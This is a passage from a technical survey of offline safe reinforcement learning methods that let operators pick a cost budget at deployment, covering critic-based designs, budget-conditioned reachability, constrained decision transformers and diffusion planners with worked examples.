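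Guo and colleagues also use the labels to identify out-of-distribution actions. They count a state-action pair as out of distribution for a given budget if taking the action would lead to exceeding that budget. A generative model and a classifier produce such pairs, and the cost critic is trained to overestimate their cost so that the actor avoids them.

This labelling pairs each trajectory with only one starting budget. In the example the starting budgets are 0, 5, 12 and 30, so for a budget of 20 the network has to interpolate between C and D. Guo and colleagues report that CCAC adapts to limits absent from training and to limits that change during a run. In the O3SRL tests at a budget of 5, however, CCAC exceeded the limit on four of eight tasks, three of them by a factor of ten or more.

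*C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) extends implicit Q-learning, an offline method that learns values without evaluating actions outside the recorded data, to constrained problems. It conditions the policy on the cost limit. Critics usually estimate discounted cost, whereas a budget often limits the undiscounted total, so C2IQL trains another model to reconstruct that total from discounted values. This removes one source of error, but the added model has errors of its own because a single discounted value doesn't determine the total.

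CAPS, the policy-switching method, uses several policies with different trade-offs between reward and cost. Chemingui and colleagues designed it as a wrapper around existing offline algorithms. At each step, it selects the policy with the highest estimated future reward among those whose estimated future cost fits the remaining budget. An operator can change the budget at any time without retraining, but the agent can choose only among the actions those policies propose. If the set contained one policy for each of the four trajectories, a budget of 10 would lead to B, just as a budget of 5 does.

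### Budget-conditioned reachability

In the methods above that learn a cost critic for a policy still in training, changing the policy changes the costs the critic must estimate. Brahmanage and Kumar avoid this problem by estimating the lowest cost any policy could achieve, which depends on the environment and its costs but not on the rewards or the policy in training.

The idea comes from reachability analysis, which identifies the states from which a system can avoid failure indefinitely. A car may be clear of an obstacle and still be going too fast to stop. Earlier versions dealt with limits that apply at every moment. Brahmanage and Kumar adapt them to a total. Let Q*_C(s, a) be the lowest expected discounted cost from state s onwards if the agent takes action a first, and V*_C(s) the lowest such value over all actions. For a remaining budget δ, the safe sets are

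safe states: all s with V*_C(s) ≤ δ

safe actions in s: all a with Q*_C(s, a) ≤ δ.

Every safe state has at least one safe action, the one with the lowest cost. The policy can then maximize reward over the safe actions, with no multiplier to tune. If the four trajectories start in the same state and take different first actions, a budget of 10 permits A and B and excludes C and D.

In a deterministic environment, a policy that tracks its remaining budget exactly and chooses only safe actions stays within that budget. Brahmanage and Kumar also prove that this rule doesn't exclude any deterministic policy that stays within the budget.

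When outcomes are random, the lowest cost of finishing can jump after a step. The update for this case, which they call soft budget tracking, is

δ′ = V*_C(s′) + (δ − Q*_C(s, a)) / γ.

The difference δ − Q*_C(s, a) is slack, the part of the budget beyond what the action is expected to need. The next state s′ receives whatever it needs at minimum, plus that slack. Take the case from the first section, with 6 left and an action that costs nothing at once but leads with equal probability to a state where finishing costs at least 0 or at least 10. The action needs 5 on average, so the slack is 1. Without discounting, the two kinds of tracking give

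| State reached | Lowest cost to finish | Exact remaining budget | Soft budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Unlucky | 10 | 6 | 11 |

The soft budgets correctly average 6. But after bad luck the agent is allowed to spend 11 when only 6 is left, and after good luck it is allowed to spend only 1 when it has 6 left.

The general proof follows the same logic. Because Q*_C(s, a) equals the immediate cost plus γ times the expected V*_C(s′), the immediate cost plus γ times the expected new budget equals exactly δ. Repeating this update at every step keeps the expected cost within the budget. The same principle sets the starting budget. If two equally likely starting states need budgets of at least 2 and 8, an overall budget of 10 becomes 7 for the first and 13 for the second.

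The soft-tracking rule gives every possible next state the same slack, even if using more of the budget would increase return much more in one state than in another. Carrara and colleagues instead let the policy decide how to divide the slack among next states. Soft tracking is simpler, but Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that it can exclude good policies that meet the average constraint. In a small grid world where they could compute the true optimum, the loss of return was slight, and it disappeared as movements became deterministic.

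The first stage of training fits the cost critic and ignores reward. It uses expectile regression, a form of averaging that weights errors above and below the estimate differently. A weight τ of 0.5 gives the ordinary mean, and lower values pull the estimate towards the lowest recorded costs. If the four trajectories share a starting state, τ = 0.5 gives the mean cost of 6.9, τ = 0.3 gives 4.5 and τ = 0.2 gives about 3.1. The true minimum is 0. This method avoids estimating costs for unrecorded actions, but it can overstate the lowest achievable cost and so rule out budgets that A would satisfy.

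For each recorded transition, the second stage draws a budget δ at random between Q*_C(s, a) and the largest possible budget, then calculates the next budget with the update rule. It keeps every transition. With exact cost estimates, B's first step would appear in training with budgets from 5 upwards, and D's first step with budgets from 30 upwards. This covers the range of budgets much more densely than CCAC's single label per trajectory.

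In the third stage, an ordinary offline algorithm maximises reward on these extended records without explicitly checking that actions are safe. The policy imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to better ones, and the records for any given budget contain only actions that fit within that budget. Brahmanage and Kumar found that they needed no further penalty.

The proof of the guarantee requires a budget at least as large as the average lowest cost over the starting states. It also requires exact values of the lowest cost and a policy that never leaves the safe set, both of which a trained system can only approximate. The guarantee applies to discounted cost, not to the undiscounted total.

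Stopping the cost critic's training at 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the planned steps led to only slightly more violations. The choice of τ mattered more. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered the policy's cost in seven of eight tasks, as the example would suggest, but in the eighth, a running ball, normalised cost rose from 0.07 to 3.79. None of the three values tested kept all eight tasks within the limit. The method stayed within the limit on average in all 38 DSRL tasks, but the main results for different tasks match different values of τ. A designer with only the records has no obvious way to find the right value.

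Another weakness of soft tracking is that it updates the budget using the critic's estimates instead of the observed cost. If those estimates are inconsistent from one step to the next, the tracked budget can drift away from the amount actually left, and the update rule does not correct this. Anyone who runs such a policy should keep a separate count of the actual cost.

### Choosing between the designs

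| Design | Training | Response to a budget absent from training | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| O3SRL | One run per budget | Needs a new run | Average |
| Budgeted MDP | One run, with a convex hull for every sample | Network interpolates | Average |
| BCORLE(λ) | One run over many multipliers | Searches for a multiplier using estimated cost | Average |
| Sauté | One run, with live interaction | Network interpolates | Every run, if the penalty is large enough |
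| CCAC | One run, plus a generative model | Network interpolates between recorded totals | Average |
| C2IQL | One run, plus a cost reconstruction model | Network interpolates | Average |
| CAPS | Several policies, trained once | Switches among existing policies | Average |
| Budget-conditioned reachability | Cost critic, then policy | Training already samples the whole range | Average; every run if the environment is deterministic |

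Training time is rarely a good reason to choose one method over another. Brahmanage and Kumar trained and evaluated their method in a few minutes on one graphics card, while the methods they compared it with took two to three hours, though they call the comparison approximate. Even three hours is a short time to train a policy that will run for months. O3SRL is a reasonable choice for one or two budgets fixed well in advance, and it has good results at tight limits.

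Budget-conditioned reachability has the strongest case for handling a continuous range of budgets. Its cost critic doesn't depend on the policy, and its training covers budgets that no recorded run spent. The case is best in deterministic environments, where exact tracking works and the guarantee holds for each run. In stochastic environments, none of the offline designs in the table can guarantee that every run stays within a budget of 10. Setting the budget to 7 instead would make runs that exceed 10 rarer, but none of the proofs establishes how large the margin must be.

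## Sequence models that are given a target return and a cost limit

Most of the designs above rely on critics, and an error in a critic's cost estimate changes the budget that the policy actually follows. A decision transformer is a neural network that uses no critic and instead learns to predict which action a recorded agent took, given the return that the agent went on to earn. When the policy runs, an operator supplies a desired return and the network predicts an action to match. In early tests, adding a cost limit as a second input to let the operator choose the budget was not enough to keep the policy safe.

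### Control as prediction

A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. It reads a sequence of items, called tokens, and predicts what comes next. Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and others introduced the decision transformer in 2021, using three tokens per step: the state, the action and the return-to-go, which is the total reward from that step to the end of the run. Liu and colleagues added a fourth, the cost-to-go, in their Constrained Decision Transformer, or CDT. For a run of T steps the two totals are

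R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T  and  Ĉₜ = cₜ + cₜ₊₁ + … + c_T.

The return-to-go and cost-to-go are easy to calculate for a recorded trajectory because all its rewards and costs are known. Training gives the network a short stretch of a trajectory (ten steps in CDT) and adjusts its weights to make the recorded actions more probable. The loss for one prediction is −log π(aₜ | recent tokens). Suppose the four trajectories in the example start in the same state with different first actions. Trajectory C starts with a return-to-go of 6 and a cost-to-go of 12. If the network assigns C's first action a probability of 0.5 given those tokens, the loss is 0.69. If the probability is 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

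When the policy runs, nobody knows the future totals, so the operator supplies the first pair. After each step, the program subtracts the reward and cost that it has just observed:

R̂ₜ₊₁ = R̂ₜ − rₜ  and  Ĉₜ₊₁ = Ĉₜ − cₜ.

Suppose the operator asks for a return of 6 with a cost limit of 12, and the first action earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 3. The next return-to-go and cost-to-go tokens are then 5 and 9. The network predicts the second action from these tokens, the first step's tokens and the new state. The cost-to-go is the remaining budget without discounting, and because it is an input, the operator can choose a new budget without retraining.

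If the second step then had a cost of 10, the cost-to-go would be −1. Costs are never negative, so no recorded trajectory contains a negative cost-to-go, and the network has not been trained to choose actions once the cost limit has been exceeded.

### Why a cost token does not ensure safety

The training loss rewards accurate imitation and does not put cost ahead of return. This is a problem when the operator requests a pair that no recorded trajectory achieved, such as a return of 8 with a cost limit of 5. Trajectory D matches the return and B matches the cost, and the loss doesn't determine which one the network will follow. Liu and colleagues tested a decision transformer, changed only by adding a cost token, on five simulated tasks with a budget of 10. Its average cost on each task was between 1.32 and 11.83 times the budget.

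CDT's main remedy is to add impossible requests to the training data. The program draws a cost limit at random from the recorded range, then a target return higher than any recorded trajectory achieves at that cost. It finds the best recorded trajectory within the limit and adds a copy whose tokens match the request. For a return of 7 and a limit of 10, that trajectory is B, with a return of 4 and a cost of 5. The copy keeps B's states and actions but adds 3 to every return-to-go and 5 to every cost-to-go. The network learns to imitate the best recorded behaviour within the cost limit when the requested return is impossible.

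CDT also predicts a normal distribution over actions and samples from it, whereas the original decision transformer outputs a single action. Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three actions that have rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The first two have a cost of 0, and the third has a cost of 10 but is missing from the dataset. A deterministic policy that wrongly extrapolates from the first two always takes the third, for a cost of 10. A policy that chooses actions in proportion to reward takes the third only half the time, which lowers the average cost to 5 but still leaves half the runs with a cost of 10. Random sampling could raise the cost if the deterministic policy would have chosen a safe action.

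The last change is an entropy term in the loss, which becomes

−log π(aₜ | recent tokens) − w H(π),

where H(π) measures how spread out the action distribution is and w sets the weight of the term. It discourages the network from becoming too certain about one action.

Removing each change in turn gave these averages over the five tasks:

| Version | Normalised return | Normalised cost | Tasks over the limit |
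|---|---|---|---|
| Full CDT | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Without relabelling | 0.85 | 1.54 | 5 of 5 |
| With deterministic actions | 0.86 | 4.55 | 4 of 5 |
| Without the entropy term | 0.82 | 0.74 | 1 of 5 |

Relabelling has the most consistent effect. Most of the apparently larger effect of deterministic actions comes from the running car, whose cost was 17.53 times the budget. The other four tasks averaged 1.30 times the budget. The entropy term made little difference.

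In a further test of relabelling, Liu and colleagues held the cost limit fixed and raised the target return. Without relabelling, the actual cost kept rising and eventually exceeded the limit, whereas with it the return levelled off and the cost stayed within the limit.

They also held the target return fixed and varied the cost limit, the case that matters most for budgets chosen at deployment. CDT's cost followed the limit closely and stayed below it, then levelled off once the limit exceeded every recorded cost. A simpler imitation policy, which took the cost limit as an input alongside the state, adapted somewhat within the recorded range. Beyond that range, its cost rose sharply on the running-car task and its return fell on other tasks.

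Relabelling is vulnerable to lucky runs, because a single trajectory with a high return and a low cost can be copied many times. Liu and colleagues tested this by falsely marking between 0.1 and 2 per cent of the running drone's high-cost trajectories as low-cost. One defence, which sometimes copies a trajectory near the best one instead of the best one, kept the average cost within budget at every level of contamination tested. Another, which removes trajectories from sparsely populated parts of the return–cost plot, exceeded the budget at 2 per cent, with a normalised cost of 1.32. The test did not include an undefended version, so it doesn't show how much either defence helped.

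The operator still has to choose a target return. Liu and colleagues warn that poor choices can degrade performance, and CDT has no theoretical safety guarantee. One cautious choice is to request a return and cost that some trajectory achieved together. With a budget of 10, that means requesting B's return of 4 and cost of 5, which leaves half the budget unused.

### Treating the cost limit as a boundary

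An operator who asks for a return of 6 wants about 6, but one who sets a cost limit of 12 accepts any cost from 0 to 12. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that earlier sequence models overlook this difference. During ordinary training, a trajectory starts with a cost-to-go of 12 only if its total cost is exactly 12. The dataset may contain very few such trajectories, even if it has many with lower costs that would also satisfy the limit.

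Their method, B2R, first removes every trajectory that exceeds the budget b. It then adds the unused part of the budget to each cost-to-go in the remaining trajectories:

Ĉ′ₜ = Ĉₜ + (b − C(τ)).

With a budget of 12, the example becomes:

| Trajectory | Original first tokens (return, cost) | B2R first tokens | B2R cost-to-go at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0 | 2, 12 | 12 |
| B | 4, 5 | 4, 12 | 7 |
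| C | 6, 12 | 6, 12 | 0 |
| D | 8, 30 | Removed | — |

The network can now learn from all three remaining trajectories how to behave when the budget is 12. At the start, only their return tokens differ, and the cost token then tracks the remaining budget. CDT's relabelling shifts tokens in a similar way, but it copies only the best safe trajectories, pairs them with unattainable returns and keeps the unsafe trajectories in the data. B2R shifts every safe trajectory and leaves its return tokens unchanged. After this shift, the data always pair each budget with the best recorded return within it. At a budget of 10, for example, B starts with the tokens 4 and 10, so the operator can request that pair.

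Su and colleagues removed the parts of B2R one at a time on nine tasks. Without the shift, costs rose on nearly all of them and often exceeded the limit, while returns stayed the same. Three other ways of adjusting the cost tokens also did better than no adjustment: spreading the unused budget evenly over the steps, assigning it to random steps, and multiplying every cost-to-go by the same factor. Random assignment worked surprisingly well, which suggests that matching the first token to the budget matters more than the exact pattern of the later tokens. Multiplication led to more violations, and it cannot adjust a trajectory with zero cost, such as A.

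Removing the filter while keeping the shift also raised costs, but this was almost inevitable. Without the filter, the shift would give D a starting cost-to-go of 12 and teach the network that D's behaviour suits that budget. B2R's last component, rotary position embedding, encodes the distance between tokens. Replacing it with a standard encoding of absolute positions raised costs and lowered returns on several tasks.

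A simpler alternative to B2R might be to give CDT a stricter cost limit than the real one. Su and colleagues tried this on four tasks, with target costs of 70, 80, 90 and 100 per cent of the budget. It worked about as well as B2R on two of them. In a task where a car drives in a circle, for example, CDT with an 80 per cent target had a return of 0.71 and a normalised cost of 0.70, against 0.71 and 0.68 for B2R. But a stricter target can't help if the network hardly responds to the cost token. In one simulated driving task, CDT's cost stayed between 1.85 and 1.97 times the budget at all four settings, while B2R's was 0.63. In another driving task every version was safe, but B2R's return was 0.48 and CDT's was at most 0.25.

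B2R's main weakness for this problem is that its filter and shift both depend on the budget, so the main experiments train a separate model for each budget. A smaller experiment prepared the data separately for budgets of 10, 20 and 40, then trained one model on the merged data. Across three tasks, this model stayed within the limit in eight of nine cases, as did the specialised models. Su and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and they tested only the three budgets used in training. A natural extension would draw a random budget for each trajectory, between the trajectory's own cost and the largest available budget. Brahmanage and Kumar do something similar for individual transitions.

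B2R also depends on having enough safe trajectories. With a budget of 10 and only 5 per cent of the safe trajectories, its cost was more than twice the budget on two of four tasks. With 20 per cent, it stayed within the budget on both of those tasks, but its cost was 2.57 times the budget on a driving task where it had been safe with less data.

The paper includes a theorem that bounds the probability of any single run exceeding the budget. The theorem assumes that the costs the policy predicts add up to less than the budget by some margin. The printed proof shows only that the actual cost is likely to stay below the budget plus that same margin, so it does not establish the theorem's claim about the budget itself.

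### Targets that the records rarely contain

B2R makes better use of cheap trajectories, but it cannot supply a high return at low cost if such runs are rare. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this limitation. With unlimited data and a network that can represent any policy, CDT's training would produce

π(a | s, target) = π_b(a | s) × P(target | s, a) / P(target | s),

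where π_b is the behaviour policy and "target" is the requested pair of return and cost. The network takes the recorded behaviour and favours actions that tended to lead to the requested pair. For the pair (6, 12), C's first action has a recorded probability of 0.2. It always leads to that pair, which itself has a probability of 0.2, so the result is 0.2 × 1 / 0.2 = 1 and the policy always chooses C. For the pair (8, 5), the formula divides zero by zero.

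Bai and colleagues prove that the difference between the target and the expected result is at most a constant times

ν(1/α + 2)H².

Here α is the smallest probability, across possible starting states, that the recorded behaviour achieves the target pair. H is the number of steps, and ν bounds the probability that any one step departs from its usual outcome. The part in brackets is 7 if the recorded behaviour achieves the pair in one run in five, and 1,002 if it does so in one run in a thousand.

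The bound is more useful as an explanation than as a safety limit. Over 300 steps, even the common pair gives a bound of 630,000 times ν, which is too loose to be useful unless the environment is almost perfectly deterministic. If the environment is completely deterministic, the bound is zero for any pair that occurs, and the trouble with rare pairs then comes from having too little data to learn them. The result for cost, as stated, also limits only how far the actual cost can fall below the target, but safety requires a limit on how far it can rise above the target.

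Their method, RCDT, makes three additions to CDT's training. One gives each trajectory a weight,

W(τ) = exp(k₁R(τ)) × sigmoid(k₂(c_lim − C(τ))).

The exponential favours high returns. The sigmoid is a smooth switch that is close to 1 for trajectories well below the reference cost c_lim and close to 0 for those well above it. With k₁ and k₂ both set to 0.5 and a reference cost of 10, chosen here for illustration, the example becomes:

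| Trajectory | Recorded share | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2.70 | 26% |
| B | 30% | 6.83 | 49% |
| C | 20% | 5.40 | 26% |
| D | 10% | 0.002 | under 0.01% |

B now accounts for about half of the training signal, but D contributes almost nothing to it, so the network would learn very little about how to use a budget of 30. The reference cost should therefore suit the whole range of budgets the operator may choose, not just the lowest.

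The other two additions rely on learned critics. The complete loss is

−Σ W(τ) log π(aₜ | recent tokens) − ηQ_R + λQ_C,

where Q_R and Q_C are the estimated future return and cost of the policy's own actions. The weight η is fixed, while λ adjusts during training like the Lagrange multiplier in fixed-budget methods, with a reference cost level in place of the budget. Bai and colleagues treat this level only as a training setting. The operator still chooses the budget through the cost token. They report better trade-offs between return and cost than earlier methods on DSRL, with one trained policy serving several cost limits.

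RCDT loses some of the simplicity that made sequence models attractive. If the cost critic underestimates cost, λ will be too low, as in other Lagrangian methods. The imitation term limits the effect of this error by keeping the policy close to the recorded behavior.

### Combining parts of different trajectories

Learned values can also find combinations that imitation misses. Suppose trajectories B and C pass through the same state halfway, and their returns and costs divide like this:

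| Trajectory | First half (return, cost) | Second half (return, cost) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1, 4 | 3, 1 | 4, 5 |
| C | 4, 4 | 2, 8 | 6, 12 |

An agent that follows C to the shared state and then follows B gets a return of 7 at a cost of 5, which is better than either recorded run. Researchers call this stitching. CDT is unlikely to learn it, because the tokens at the start of C are 6 and 12, the return and cost of C as it was recorded. At a budget of 5, B2R would remove all of C, including its useful first half.

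A critic can find the combination because it learns from single steps or short stretches. Once it has learned that B's second half gives a return of 3 at a cost of 1, it can add these to the 4 and 4 of C's first half. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use critics in this way. Their method, QPT, trains a transformer with CDT's four tokens and its relabelling of impossible requests. The loss is

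imitation error − α₁Q_R + α₂Q_C.

The imitation error is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. QPT divides each of the other two weights by the average size of the corresponding critic's estimates, so that large rewards or costs don't outweigh the imitation term.

QPT trains two critics for return and two for cost, and uses the lower estimate from each pair to calculate training targets. This is a common precaution against overestimating returns, but for cost it makes actions look safer. Using the higher cost estimate would be more cautious.

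QPT also uses its critics while the policy runs. From the candidate actions its single transformer generates, it rejects those whose predicted cost exceeds the limit and takes the one with the highest predicted return among the rest. Suppose 10 units of budget remain and three candidate actions have predicted returns of 8, 6 and 4, with predicted costs of 12, 9 and 3. QPT rejects the first and takes the second. CAPS applies the same rule to a small set of trained policies. Filtering actions in QPT reduces the need to tune the target tokens by hand, but it makes safety depend on the cost critic at every step.

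Hu and colleagues report that their method achieves higher returns and satisfies constraints better than earlier methods across the 38 DSRL tasks, and that it adapts to new limits without retraining. CQDT (2025) also adds learned values to a sequence model, and GAS (2026) addresses how to balance reward and cost in generative methods more broadly.

### Several limits at once

A delivery robot might have one budget for energy and another for time spent near pedestrians. Liu and colleagues note that their approach extends directly to several constraints, and CoPDT (2025) is a decision transformer built to handle them. The obvious way to handle several constraints is to give each one its own cost-to-go token and update each token separately.

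Adding targets is difficult because the records must contain suitable combinations of all of them. Bai and colleagues say that their proof extends to any number of targets, with α becoming the probability of achieving all of them together. If one run in ten matches the requested return and energy use, and one in ten of those also matches the time near pedestrians, α falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the bracket in their bound rises from 12 to 102. B2R's shift should help, because a run would only need to stay within each limit instead of matching it exactly, but Su and colleagues tested it with one constraint at a time.

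## Planning whole trajectories with a diffusion model

The sequence models in the last section choose one action at a time. A planner instead works out a trajectory of future states and actions before acting, so it can compare the trajectory's total predicted cost with the budget. TREBI, the planner from Lin and colleagues, first calculates the ideal distribution of trajectories for a given budget. It then samples from an approximation of that distribution using a diffusion model, a type of generative model best known for producing images.

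### The best distribution within a budget

TREBI treats the choice of a policy as the choice of a distribution q over trajectories. The ideal q has the highest expected return, Σ q(τ)R(τ), that is possible under two conditions:

q(τ) = 0 for every trajectory with C(τ) > b, and

KL(q‖p) ≤ ε,

where p is the recorded distribution and ε the divergence limit. A solution exists as long as enough of the recorded behaviour fits the budget.

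To find it, leave out the trajectories that exceed the budget and introduce two multipliers, μ for the divergence limit and λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. The expression to maximise is then

Σ q(τ)R(τ) − μ( Σ q(τ) ln(q(τ)/p(τ)) − ε ) − λ( Σ q(τ) − 1 ).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each q(τ) is zero:

R(τ) − μ( ln(q(τ)/p(τ)) + 1 ) − λ = 0.

The logarithm of q(τ)/p(τ) therefore equals R(τ)/μ plus a constant that is the same for every trajectory. Writing α for 1/μ gives

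q(τ) = p(τ) exp(αR(τ)) / Z if C(τ) ≤ b, and 0 otherwise.

Z is the sum of p(τ) exp(αR(τ)) over the trajectories within budget, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. The solution assigns zero probability to every trajectory that exceeds the budget and reweights the others according to their returns. Chen and colleagues use the same distribution as the target for their planner.

With α = 0.5, the four-trajectory example works out as follows:

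| Trajectory | Recorded share | exp(0.5 × return) | Product | Share at budget 12 | Share at budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 2.72 | 1.09 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.2 | 20.09 | 4.02 | 0.55 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 54.60 | 5.46 | 0 | 0 |

The expected return is 4.8 at a budget of 12 and 3.3 at a budget of 5. The products in the fourth column don't depend on the budget, which only determines which rows to delete before rescaling. A model of p and a way to estimate return and cost are therefore enough for any budget, including one chosen at deployment.

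### Why α should change with the budget

In the derivation, α is not a free choice. Substituting the solution into the divergence limit gives

α E[R] − ln Z = ε,

where the expectation is over q. Both E[R] and Z depend on which trajectories fit the budget, so the α that satisfies this equation does too. The next table compares the α that uses up a divergence limit of 1 with a fixed α of 0.5.

| Budget | α needed for ε = 1 | Expected return | Divergence if α = 0.5 | Expected return if α = 0.5 |
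|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.65 | 3.9 | 0.48 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 1.06 | 5.6 | 0.41 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 6.9 | 0.54 | 6.2 |

There is no simple rule for how α should change with the budget. At a budget of 5, only A and B remain and their returns differ by only 2, so it takes a large α to use the rest of the divergence limit. Tightening the limit to ε = 0.4 reverses the order of the first two rows, and α should then be about 0.30 at a budget of 5 and 0.49 at 12. At a budget of 5, deleting C and D already uses most of the tighter limit, which leaves little room for favouring B over A.

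Lin and colleagues find the exact relation hard to derive for a real system, so they use one fixed α for all budgets. They support this choice with a second derivation, in which they label each trajectory "optimal" with a probability proportional to exp(αR(τ)) and then look for the distribution within budget closest to the recorded trajectories with that label. The solution has the same form, but ε does not appear in the problem and the designer picks α.

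With α fixed, the planner has no explicit divergence limit, and its distance from the data varies with the budget. To control that distance, a designer could solve the equation for α numerically, using the returns and costs of the recorded runs. The divergence rises with α, so a bisection search would find the right value. For a planner that looks only a short way ahead, this value would be a rough guide.

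The calculation also assumes that the agent can choose its trajectory, which is true only if the environment is deterministic. When outcomes are random, a trajectory depends on luck as well as the agent's actions. In the earlier case, 6 of the budget is left and an action leads with equal probability to a further cost of 0 or 10. If the recorded agents always took that action, deleting the trajectories over budget leaves a plan in which the further cost is always 0. The divergence of this plan is only ln 2, or 0.69, but an agent that follows it exceeds the budget half the time. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion from policies to trajectories is exact only for deterministic environments. In random environments, ε limits how much a plan can rely on luck, but fixing α removes that explicit limit.

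### How a diffusion model generates data

Real trajectories are too numerous to list in a table, so TREBI needs a model that can sample from p. A diffusion model learns to do this by removing noise from data.

Training begins with a recorded trajectory τ⁰ and adds random noise to it. There are N levels of noise. At level i, the noisy version is

τⁱ = √āᵢ τ⁰ + √(1 − āᵢ) u,

where u is random noise from a standard normal distribution and āᵢ is a preset number that falls from nearly 1 at the first level to nearly 0 at the last. If one entry of the trajectory is a speed of 2 and āᵢ is 0.81, the noisy entry is 1.8 + 0.44u. At a level where āᵢ is 0.01, it is 0.2 + 0.995u, and the original speed has almost disappeared.

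A neural network takes the noisy trajectory and the noise level and predicts the noise u. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. If the prediction is good, subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling recovers the original trajectory. In the example with āᵢ = 0.81, if u was 1, the noisy speed is about 2.24. Predicting exactly 1 gives back the original speed of 2, while predicting 0.8 gives about 2.10.

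To generate a new trajectory, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time. Each step draws the next trajectory from a normal distribution,

τⁱ⁻¹ ~ N( μ(τⁱ, i), Σⁱ ),

whose mean μ comes from the network's noise prediction and whose variance Σⁱ comes from the preset schedule. After N steps no noise remains. Different starting noise leads to different trajectories, and a well-trained model produces common kinds of trajectory more often than rare ones, in about the proportions of the data.

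The small steps matter because a very noisy trajectory could have come from many originals, and the network's best prediction is an average over them. If half the recorded cars pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, this average runs into the obstacle. After a small step removes only some of the noise, the trajectory can still end up on either side, and random variation then moves it towards one of them. Later predictions average only over trajectories on that side.

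### Trajectories as one-dimensional images

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) applied diffusion models, already used to generate images and sound, to planning. Its model, Diffuser, is the basis of TREBI. Diffuser stores a trajectory as a grid with one column per time step and one row for each number in the state or action. For a robot with 17 state measurements and 6 motor commands, a 32-step plan would be a grid of 23 rows and 32 columns.

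This grid resembles an image that is one pixel high. Each time step is a pixel, and the 23 numbers in its column correspond to the pixel's red, green and blue values. Image models use two-dimensional convolutions, which are operations that process small neighbourhoods of pixels. Diffuser's convolutions run along time only, because neighbouring time steps are related in the same way everywhere in a plan, whereas the order of the rows is arbitrary. The network is a U-Net, a design common in image diffusion that compresses its input and then expands it again to combine coarse structure with detail.

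In one denoising step, each part of the plan adjusts mainly to the parts just before and after it. Over many denoising steps, these local adjustments spread and can make the whole plan coherent. They also allow Diffuser to combine pieces of different recordings. Janner and colleagues trained it only on straight trajectories, and it produced V-shaped ones by joining two lines where they crossed. Diffuser might therefore find the combination from the last section that follows the first half of C and then the second half of B, for a return of 7 at a cost of 5.

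Diffuser generates the states and actions of all time steps together. A conventional model predicts one state at a time and uses each prediction to make the next, so early errors carry over into later steps. Diffuser avoids this build-up of errors, although its plans can still contain transitions that the real environment wouldn't allow. When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser as an ordinary predictive model inside a standard trajectory optimiser, it did no better than random. They concluded that its strength comes from combining prediction and planning, not from more accurate prediction.

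### Guiding the samples

On its own, Diffuser imitates the records. To get better trajectories, the program has to sample from p(τ)h(τ), where h is larger for more desirable trajectories. TREBI's target without the budget uses h(τ) = exp(αR(τ)).

Janner and colleagues do this by shifting the mean of each denoising step:

new mean = μ + Σⁱg, where g = ∇ log h.

The gradient, ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes with each entry of the plan. Here log h is αR, so g is α∇R and each shift moves the plan in the direction that raises its return fastest. The gradient comes from a separate network that predicts the return of a noisy plan.

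The reason for this particular shift is easiest to see with a single number x. A normal distribution with mean m and variance v has a log density of −(x − m)²/2v plus a constant. If log h is a straight line with slope g, multiplying the density by h adds gx to this expression. Completing the square gives

−(x − (m + vg))²/2v + constant,

which is a normal distribution with the same variance and a mean of m + vg. With a mean of 3, a variance of 0.5 and a slope of 0.4, the new mean is 3.2.

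The rule is exact only if log h is a straight line. If log h is a smooth curve, the rule is a good approximation because the curve is nearly straight over the short distance covered by one step. If log h jumps within that distance, the slope at one point gives little information about log h on the other side of the jump.

Guidance leaves the diffusion model unchanged, so one trained model can plan for different goals. In their 2022 maze tests, Janner and colleagues fixed the start and goal of each plan and let their model, Diffuser, fill in the rest. On a scale where 100 matches a reference expert, Diffuser averaged 119.5 when the goal stayed the same and 129.4 when it changed from run to run, while implicit Q-learning's average fell from 47.0 to 16.9.

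Diffuser's advantage was smaller when the goal didn't change and the planner used return gradients. Across nine datasets of simulated walking and running, it averaged 77.5, against 77.0 for implicit Q-learning and 78.9 for the best method in the comparison. It is therefore useful for safety budgets mainly because its objective can change after training.

### A budget with a soft edge

Adding the budget to h gives

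log h(τ) = αR(τ) if C(τ) ≤ b, and −∞ otherwise.

This cannot guide sampling. For a plan within budget, the gradient is α∇R, which contains no information about cost and may push the plan over the limit. Whether a plan is 1 unit over budget or 100, log h is minus infinity for it and for nearby plans, so there is no slope leading back.

Lin and colleagues therefore replace the cut-off with a penalty that grows with the excess. The softened return is

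R(τ) − n(C(τ) − b) if C(τ) > b, and R(τ) otherwise,

where n is the penalty per unit of cost over budget. With it, the gradient has two cases:

g = α∇R if C(τ) ≤ b, and

g = α(∇R − n∇C) if C(τ) > b.

The cost term in the second case points a plan back towards the budget. In exchange, trajectories over budget keep some probability. At a budget of 5 with α = 0.5, trajectory C is 7 over, so its softened return is 6 − 7n, and D's is 8 − 25n. The target distribution then contains these shares:

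| n | A | B | C | D | Total over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 17% | 31% | 43% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 55% | 17% | 0.3% | 18% |
| 1 | 32% | 65% | 3.5% | under 0.01% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 0.1% | under 0.01% | 0.1% |

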